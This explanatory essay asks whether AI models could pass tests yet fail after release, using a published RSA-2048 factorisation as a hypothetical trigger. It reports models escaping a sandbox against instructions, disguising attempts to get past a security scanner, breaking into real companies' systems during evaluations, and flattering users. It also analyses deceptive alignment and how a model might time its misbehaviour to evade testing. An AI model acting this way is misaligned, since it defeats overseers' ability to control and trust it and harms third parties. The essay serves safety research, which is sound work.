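Besides helping with the factoring records, AI systems found new attacks in 2026. In July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Human experts had studied HAWK for more than two years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, the model found the weakness in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, and a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography mostly managed the project.

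An attacker now needs about 2^38 operations to find the secret key of HAWK's smallest test version, down from about 2^64, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process, Birch writes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that no system in use depended on HAWK. But if the company in the earlier example had adopted HAWK to escape the quantum threat, its agent would have depended on a scheme much weaker than HAWK's designers had believed.

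In November, Google DeepMind's agents improved attacks on RSA in work with researchers from UC San Diego and the French institute Inria. Their method for forging signatures with 1024-bit keys is 1,600 times better than the best earlier attack, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). They also showed that padding with fixed data gives no protection if the attacker controls at least about half of the block to be signed. A second method factors many keys of the same length together, which reduces the computation needed for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30. Neither method threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

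Rumours about RSA circulated in late November, but the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November attacks the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead. The US government chose these standards to protect data and signatures from quantum computers. The algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that an independent group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long.

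The same cryptographers expect others to improve the algorithm but don't know whether it will ever become practical. Anthropic tested whether it could extend the method into a practical attack on widely used systems and concluded that it couldn't. Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, but has less long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind them.

### Deadlines for replacing RSA

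The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to classify algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers as obsolete in 2030 and prohibit them after 2035, according to OpenNET's *Google оценил возможности квантового компьютера, необходимые для взлома RSA-2048*. Khaama Press' *Elon Musk Raises Fears of AI Breaking RSA-2048 Encryption* reports that a NIST roadmap published in October 2026 makes 2035 the main target for US federal systems and sets earlier deadlines for some high-priority ones.

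On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other US government bodies urged operators of national security systems to begin the change immediately. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, writes that they were concerned about the cost and risk of delay, not an imminent break. Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and four other companies endorsed the advice the same day.

None of these dates is a forecast of when someone will factor RSA-2048. NIST estimates that organisations have historically taken 10 to 20 years to adopt new algorithms, so they have to start long before they expect a break. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, which makes the change urgent for any information that must stay secret for a long time.

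Signatures carry a different risk because a forged instruction works only while some system still accepts the old key. If the company in the example replaced its RSA key before anyone could forge its signatures, later advances against RSA would not expose its agent. It could switch to a hash-based scheme, which, according to AI Frontiers' commentary, should survive even if public-key encryption becomes impossible. But if someone secretly broke RSA in 2031 and the company kept its old key until the 2035 deadline, its agent would be open to forged instructions for four years.

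## What failures has real use revealed that testing had missed?

A test can miss a failure because the inputs that cause it are too rare, outside the set that testers search, or impossible to construct yet. In five documented cases, four with language models and one with diesel cars, the main problem was that testers searched too narrow a set or measured the wrong thing. None of the five failures was triggered by an event that testers could not fake, such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048. In each case, someone could have set up the relevant conditions in advance, sometimes with very little effort.

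This is only weak evidence that no such models exist. A model that would fail only when the factors were present would have behaved well so far, so it would not appear in any record of past failures.

### Longer conversations and longer tasks

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to selected users in more than 169 countries. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of use, reports that 71 per cent of users gave its answers a thumbs up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, and users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. A few people's sessions lasted two hours.

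Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to a style Microsoft hadn't intended. The company admitted it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". It did not describe its pre-release tests, but argued that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab".

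Testers probably missed this failure because they didn't try long enough conversations. Rarity is a poor explanation. Microsoft reported in a later post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a random sample of 500 would almost certainly have included one. But before release there were no ordinary users' conversations to sample. A tester could have found the failure in an afternoon, but testers who expected people to search for information had little reason to chat for two hours.

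Microsoft first responded by restricting how people used the model. It limited each session to five turns, where a turn is one question and its reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. The limits made deployment more like the short searches Microsoft had planned for, whereas developers usually respond to a gap between testing and deployment by testing more. The limits also prevented the long conversations some users wanted. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and let users choose between more precise and more creative replies.

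Three years later OpenAI had a similar problem with tasks that can last for hours or days. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored what it did. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

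In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was working on a public benchmark, and the benchmark's instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and submitted its results to the website. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another incident, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised its next attempt so that the scanner wouldn't block it, and openly explained this in its comments to the user.

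A long task gives a model more chances to do something it rarely does. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of trying to get round a restriction, it would try at least once in about 2 per cent of 20-step tasks and about 86 per cent of 2,000-step tasks. Testers could discover this tendency by running enough short tasks.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A model that forgets a restriction only after several hours will pass short tests, so testers have to run long ones to see the failure. The scanner incident also shows that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the result is not, so a test that judges one action at a time may miss the failure.

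OpenAI's evaluations had covered too narrow a set of tasks, but its monitoring caught the incidents while few people had access to the model. The company paused that access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that tracks each whole task and can pause it. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing.

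Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. But it published no counts and acknowledged that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but evaluations built from past incidents are best suited to catching similar ones.

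### Evaluations that reached real organisations

The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

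Each of these evaluations measured hacking skill by giving the model a fictional scenario and asking it to retrieve a secret from another machine on the network. The model was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines did have access. When the models reached real systems, they at first treated those systems as part of the exercise.

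In this case the distribution shift happened inside the test itself. In six runs, the testers unknowingly exposed real companies to the model while trying to measure what it could do to imaginary ones.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company and continued in all four of its runs. An internal research model concluded on its own that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

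Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The systems correctly gave the year as 2026, and the model counted this as part of the evidence that someone had staged the environment, though one might expect a recent date to suggest real use. A model can therefore behave badly in real conditions because it mistakes them for a test, even if it never planned to wait until deployment to misbehave.

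Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support that reading, but they don't excuse the runs in which a model continued after recognising that a target was real. They also can't explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, although the testers had deliberately given it access.

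Nobody noticed the three incidents as they happened. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the incidents the next. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic planned to monitor evaluation transcripts continuously and to check outside suppliers' environments more rigorously. It also said the models had run without the safeguards it adds to public releases, which it believes would have blocked the behaviour.

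The testers did not mean to cover contact with real systems. They could have studied this situation safely by building a closed network with convincing copies of some outside companies, telling the model that it had no internet access, and watching what it did when it found the copies. They didn't because nobody thought the instructions might be false.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

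In April 2025, OpenAI missed a serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, even though it had tried the update on real users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing people. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's pre-launch tests. Automated evaluations cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly cover direct harm by malicious users, but also some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts spend time talking with the model, and a small number of users receive it in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to the old and new versions.

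The automated results for this update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the experts' impressions and the favourable results, and it launched the update.

OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations did not specifically track sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section against sycophantic behaviour. OpenAI therefore knew about this kind of failure and could have tested for it before launch.

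The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in them.

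The three reasons for a miss only partly explain this case. The automated evaluations did not measure sycophancy, but the A/B test used real conversations and probably produced many sycophantic replies. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a test on one user in ten thousand would have involved about 50,000 people. The test could not distinguish flattery from help that people had good reason to like. This was an overseer's mistake, and a better search for inputs would not have corrected it.

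OpenAI also says that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its work. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results look good.

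### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Of these cases, Volkswagen's diesel cars most resemble a model with a trigger condition, although engineers wrote the rule themselves. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The tests measured the right quantity, but always in conditions that the software could recognise.

In the standard US test, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads in California. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The table gives the cars' average emissions of nitrogen oxides, which can aggravate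 asthma. The legal limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Vehicle A (g/km) | Vehicle B (g/km) | Vehicle C (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not part of the laboratory tests |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hilly country road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not driven |
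| San Francisco streets | Not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |

WVU Today (2015), the news service of the researchers' university, West Virginia University, later confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. Wikimedia Commons' *VW NOx emissions WVU* identifies Vehicle A as a Jetta and Vehicle B as a Passat. Both cars easily met the NOx limit in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 28 to 68 times its laboratory level, and the Passat 22 to 51 times.

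Several innocent explanations cannot explain a gap this large. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally increases emissions, while the cars on the road had already warmed up. The researchers found no fault codes in any of the cars. The Jetta emitted more while its filter was burning off soot, but only by 19 to 97 per cent on the routes where this happened. Vehicle C stayed close to the limit on most routes, although it emitted about ten times the limit in the hills.

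A more demanding laboratory test would not have revealed the full problem. In a test with faster and harder driving, the Jetta exceeded the limit by about 58 per cent when its filter was not burning off soot, but its emissions were still only about a ninth of its lowest average on the road. The Passat stayed far below the limit. Some road tests could also have missed the problem. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

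According to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned the work to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The researchers were not looking for fraud. In their report, they considered ordinary engineering explanations for the Passat's results, such as an undersized catalyst, and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Their measurements showed that something was wrong but could not show that it was deliberate.

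Regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception on 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the researchers submitted their report. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the affected cars had been on sale since 2008 and could emit up to 40 times the limit. The first notice covered about 482,000 of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final total at about 590,000, including cars with larger engines.

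According to the US Justice Department's account, as reported by DieselNet, engineers changed the software in 2014 so that a car started in "street mode" and switched to a cleaner "dyno mode" when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which helps detect a test because a car on rollers doesn't need steering.

The revised Volkswagen software let cars pollute until it detected signs of a test, whereas the RSA-2048 model behaves well by default. Testers could therefore expose the software by removing those signs, without having to forge anything. Portable equipment let them measure emissions on the road, where the failure was common but the official tests did not look.

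Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felony charges, and the Justice Department described the software as a means of getting round the US testing process. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already changed its testing in September 2015, a week after it publicly accused the company. In a letter to manufacturers, EPA (2015) warned that it might test any vehicle in conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, in addition to the standard laboratory tests. Software that recognised only the standard tests would no longer be enough to hide a car's emissions.

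## Would ordinary training produce a model that depends on such a condition?

Volkswagen's engineers wrote a rule that made their cars run differently during tests. With AI models, the main worry is that training will produce such a rule without anyone intending it. Experiments show that ordinary training can produce models whose good behaviour depends on an incidental feature of the training data. There is much less evidence that it produces models that deliberately behave well until testing ends.

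### Equally good models that differ after release

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Developers can't tell these models apart with a standard test, so arbitrary details of the process determine which one they get.

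One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit the data, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in a city of a million people, the ten-day version predicts a peak of about 300,000 people infected at once, and the two-day version predicts about 45,000.

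Large neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images the 50 models averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

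The lower average is a familiar effect of distribution shift, but the wider spread is a sign of underspecification, because the same data and method produced classifiers with different weaknesses. Developers can check for underspecification by training several copies and comparing them on a new kind of input. If the copies disagree, the training data did not determine how to handle it. But someone has to supply the input, so the check can't show what the copies would do with the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody knows.

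A classifier that mislabels a blurred picture has failed benignly, in Christiano's sense. Underspecification explains why untested behaviour can vary, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would act competently and cause harm.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Training can also leave open which goal a model's behaviour will fit later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a case in which a model in a new setting still has the skills to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also fitted its behaviour in training. This definition doesn't require the model to contain an explicit goal or to want anything.

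*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even if every reward is correct, from goal misspecification, in which developers train for the wrong objective. OpenAI's sycophantic update was closer to misspecification, because users' ratings could reward flattery during training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a player starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points.

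1. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. They then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.
3. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.
4. To find out what it was heading for, they let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

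Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same score in training, and the agent learned to move right, which was apparently easier. The part of the agent that estimates future reward learned a third pattern, giving high values to positions near the end wall whether or not a coin was there.

A simple success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) followed the same training method and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that just moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent because it often ran into the coin by accident, so the agent's success rate is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin.

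Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether an agent fails because it pursues the wrong goal or because it is incompetent. They compare the probability of the agent's path if it were heading for some goal with the path's probability under a fixed rule that has no goal. In a small grid, this gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got lost when its starting point changed, the probability was about 7 per cent. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex settings.

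Sometimes running a model for longer is enough to expose the wrong goal. In another game, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters. Shah and colleagues trained an agent for 25 steps at a time, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it got fewer apples. An agent trained for 100 steps at a time did not make this mistake.

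Language models can make similar mistakes. Shah and colleagues showed the model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, where the right approach was to ask for both values before answering. When they gave it problems with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked needless questions like "What's 6?", even though none of the examples included a needless question.

Some features always stay fixed during training, and a model can come to depend on any of them. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for a user before the COVID-19 pandemic. It keeps booking them during the pandemic, although it knows she would prefer video calls. Their list of fixed features includes the fact that quantum computers have not replaced classical ones, which is close to the RSA-2048 case.

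These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because researchers designed many of them to produce it. The agents also did nothing to hide the failure, which anyone could see by moving the coin.

Making a model more capable won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a model that predicts the results of its actions more accurately will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but may also pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

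### The argument for deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesised state of a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues set out the argument for it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). It has five premises:

1. Training produces a model that searches for actions that serve some goal.
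2. This goal differs from the one the developers are training for.
3. The goal extends beyond the next change to the model, so what happens after that change matters to it.
4. The model understands that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
5. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

If all five are true, the model can best protect its goal by acting as if it shared the developers' goal. Once it concludes that nobody will modify it any more, it has no further reason to do so.

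Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes two journeys in training and three after release. If it goes to B in training, the developers correct its goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times after release. A robot whose goal covered only the current journey would go to B on its first journey, and the developers would see the problem.

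The robot's strategy depends on knowing when training has ended. If it can't tell, it could go to B with some probability p on each journey. The average number of visits to B is then p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)². The first two terms cover the cases where it goes to B during training, and the last covers those where it finishes training with its goal unchanged.

Under these rules, the best value of p is 5/9, or about 0.56, slightly lower than the 0.61 that Hubinger and colleagues give. Both values give an average of about 1.13 visits, and at 5/9 the robot has an 80 per cent chance of giving itself away in training. If it had a reliable sign that training had ended, it could make three visits without giving itself away. The paper lists several possible signs, including a longer running time, a larger store of memories and a published factorisation of RSA-2048.

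### How plausible are the premises?

A model could learn about its own training in several ways. For example, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model that forecasts technology share prices might receive data about current AI systems and work out its own situation from that data. The model might also reasonably infer that training will end. The premise is only that the model expects this, so it could be true even if the developers never stopped training.

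The premise about long-term goals is harder to support. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage a goal about what happens after the model is changed. They think this is most likely when a task requires planning across episodes. Training on tasks that last for days may encourage longer plans, but a model can plan a week's work without having any goal about what its later versions do.

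Some arguments for expecting deceptive alignment rely on counting goals. Many goals agree with the intended one on all the training data, and most of them differ from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that if a model's goal becomes fixed once the model starts to behave well for strategic reasons, that goal will probably be a wrong one. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a related argument. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate a model to do well. The goals that would lead it to do well without seeking power in this way are much more specific.

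However, we can't work out how probable each goal is by counting the possible goals, because training doesn't select among them at random. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Colour and shape had been equally good guides in training, yet the agent chose the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. A bias like this could favour either deceptive or honest goals.

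A deceptively aligned model also has to spend computation working out what its developers want and looking for opportunities to stop cooperating, while a model that shares their goal can put all its computation into the task. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that pressure for speed would favour the honest model. But pressure for simplicity might favour the deceptive one, which can infer the developers' goal from its surroundings instead of storing a full description of it. They call their analysis speculative and distinguish between whether the conditions are possible and whether they are likely.

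In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith notes that flawed feedback may produce a model that sometimes lies or cheats but would not try to take over the world as soon as it could.

### Do penalties remove bad behaviour or relocate it?

Adversarial training penalises the failures that an adversary finds. A model can avoid the penalty by never misbehaving, or by misbehaving only on inputs unlike those the adversary tried. Both behaviours get the same training score. If the second is easier to learn, more testing may just shift the failures to untested inputs.

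Deceptive alignment would make this worse. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that correcting a model that misbehaves too early could improve its planning without changing its goal. The model might then stop making mistakes that developers can detect.

Experiments with simple agents give mixed evidence. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin wherever it was. But they also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner. These agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

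We can't infer from either experiment how a deceptively aligned model would respond, because these agents did not understand training and had no reason to hide anything. The experiments do show that correcting some failures can fix others that nobody tested. But the researchers could put the coin wherever they wanted during training, and nobody can put the factors of RSA-2048 into 2 per cent of the training data because nobody knows them.

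### Would a waiting model show signs in training?

In 2018 Christiano gave a reason to think that developers could detect malign failures before they happen. A model gains skill only because training improves its score on the training data, so a part of the model that does nothing in training cannot become skilful. A model that later misbehaves competently must therefore be using machinery that was also active in training. Developers could look for that machinery while the model processes ordinary data, without having to produce the condition that triggers the misbehaviour.

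He compared this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. If the aliens only watched what the humans did, they might conclude that humans always solve the problems they are given. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans were cooperating only out of fear and would escape at the first opportunity.

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, was sympathetic to the argument but thought it assumed that AI systems would not perform well outside their training data, which he wasn't confident of. Christiano replied that he was not assuming this. He said a model may be very capable on new inputs, but the parts that make it capable must have done something in training, because nothing else could have made them intelligent. Shah said this made sense.

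The CoinRun agent fits Christiano's argument, since it ran past the coin with the same skills it had used on every training level. It also shows how difficult detection could be, because until someone moved the coin, those skills looked just like those of an agent trying to get it. Developers have to work out what a model's skills are for, which is one aim of methods for inspecting its internals.

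Christiano's argument also supports the earlier objection that nothing in ordinary training favours a dedicated RSA-2048 rule. A more plausible danger is a model that often works out whether misbehaviour would serve its goal. In training the answer would always be no, but the model would still do the reasoning, and developers might be able to find it.

### New information can create a trigger

A model can respond to a trigger without having a rule about it in advance. Suppose a model has an unintended goal but behaves well because it expects its developers to catch and correct any misbehaviour. It then reads a factorisation of RSA-2048 and checks that it is correct. It concludes that its training must have ended, or that it can now get past security measures that used to stop it, and changes its plan. Before it read the factorisation, the model had no rule about RSA-2048 for an inspection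 to find.

Shah and colleagues tell a similar story about an AI programmer. In training, people reward it for good changes to their software, and it learns the goal of getting them to click the "merge" button, which accepts a change. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. But the AI also has internet access, and as it learns more about itself and the world, it finds that it could get more clicks by stealing money and bribing people. Its goal stays the same as it learns new ways to achieve it. Shah and colleagues consider the story's details quite implausible, but they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

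This possibility weakens the objection that ordinary training would never build a cryptographic trigger, because general reasoning could produce the same behaviour. It also limits how much Christiano's argument helps, because the model's goal and reasoning would both be active in training, but the model would not yet have reached the dangerous conclusion. Developers would need to predict what the model would conclude from facts it had not yet learned, which is harder than finding a rule it already contains.

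### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that waits for testing to end needs some way to tell that it has ended. It is therefore important to measure evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. In the OpenAI experiment described earlier, a model told conventional tests from real conversations with few mistakes. Measured evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025.

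Results like these depend on how researchers measure awareness. A model may recognise a test when asked whether it is in one, yet never consider the question while it works. Researchers can also count how often the model mentions testing in its written reasoning. That count misses tests that the model recognises but does not mention, and it can rise either because the model recognises more tests or because it mentions them more often.

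Even a model that is very accurate at telling real use from tests may not be able to hide bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it judges a situation to be real, and its judgements are as accurate as those in OpenAI's experiment. It would misbehave in about 946 of every 1,000 real conversations, but also in up to 11 of every 1,000 conventional tests. At 11 per 1,000, a series of 300 tests would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing it if its errors were independent. To stay hidden through a long series of tests, it would have to wait for stronger evidence that a situation was real, and the factors of RSA-2048 would be very strong evidence.

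A model can also recognise every test and still behave the same way in real use. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people when he says he is confident that his best friend would not kill him, even if the friend has never had the chance. High evaluation awareness makes good test results less reassuring, but it is not evidence that the model plans to misbehave later.

In the accidental intrusions that Anthropic investigated, one model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and another carried on. None of the three models involved behaved well because it thought it was in a test and then misbehaved because it thought it was not. But a model whose behaviour depended on a much rarer sign might have acted in any of the ways these three did.

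A better test of disposition would give a model the same task twice and change only the evidence about whether the situation is real. Researchers can vary dates, news and simulated companies, or try to suppress evaluation awareness directly, but they can't create every condition. Carlsmith gives the example of a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, which developers might want to test but can't yet create, even if the test would be safe.

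## What can clean tests and estimates say about failures never seen?

Developers often have to decide whether to release a model that has passed every test, without having seen an example of the failure they fear. Statistics can show how reassuring a clean test record is, but only if the tests resemble later use. Newer methods are designed to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has observed, but they also depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. If the failure is triggered by an event such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048, that assumption largely determines the estimate.

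### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose that test inputs and later inputs are independent and identically distributed (iid), which means that each one comes separately from the same unchanging distribution. Suppose also that the developer starts with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Hubinger showed that after n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in m uses is then m/(m + n + 1). The result follows in four steps:

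1. With a uniform prior and n clean trials so far, the next trial will be clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 before any trials and 2/3 after one clean trial.
2. If the next trial is clean, the record has n + 1 clean trials, so the one after that will be clean with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on.
3. The probability that all m uses are clean is the product of m such fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (n + 1)/(m + n + 1).
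4. Subtracting this from 1 gives m/(m + n + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next 10,000 uses, 50 per cent over the next million and 99.9 per cent over the next billion. A clean test record is therefore reassuring only if the model will face far fewer inputs in use than in testing, which is rarely true of a popular product.

The 99.9 per cent figure depends heavily on the prior, and the tests can't show which prior was reasonable. A uniform prior, which Hubinger calls conservative, gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million. A developer might instead start with a 50 per cent chance that the model never fails and spread the other 50 per cent uniformly over the possible failure rates. After the same million tests, this developer would put the chance of a failure in a billion uses at about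 one in a million.

Clean tests provide some evidence whatever the prior. If the model failed on three in every million inputs, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing all of a million tests. A developer whose model passes them all can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than that. But a rate just below it would still produce almost 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

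A similar formula applies to a model that misbehaves on purpose but can't tell tests from real use. Suppose it behaves acceptably with probability p on each input, and succeeds if it passes all n tests and then misbehaves at least once in m uses. Its chance of success is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which is greatest when pᵐ = n/(m + n). If a model with this value of p passes the tests, it misbehaves at least once in use with probability m/(m + n), almost the same as before. With a million tests and 10,000 uses, it would fail the tests about 63 per cent of the time. With the same tests and a billion uses, it could misbehave so rarely that it would fail them less than 1 per cent of the time.

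### If one failure is not a disaster

The same tests can give developers more assurance if their system can survive a few failures. Using numerical experiments, Hubinger found that if a disaster requires d failures at any time, its probability is roughly the probability when one failure is enough, raised to the power d. In the example with 10,000 uses, the 1 per cent chance falls to about one in 10,000 if a disaster takes two failures, and one in a million if it takes three. If it takes two failures in a row, the chance is only about one in 100 million.

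Over a billion uses, tolerating one failure in total hardly helps, because the chance of at least two is still about 99.8 per cent. Tolerating failures unless two occur in a row helps much more, because the chance of two in a row is about 0.2 per cent under the same assumptions.

These gains depend on failures being independent. If someone published the factors of RSA-2048, many users might paste them into a chatbot over the following week. A model that fails whenever it sees those factors would fail every time, so a second failure would be about as likely as the first.

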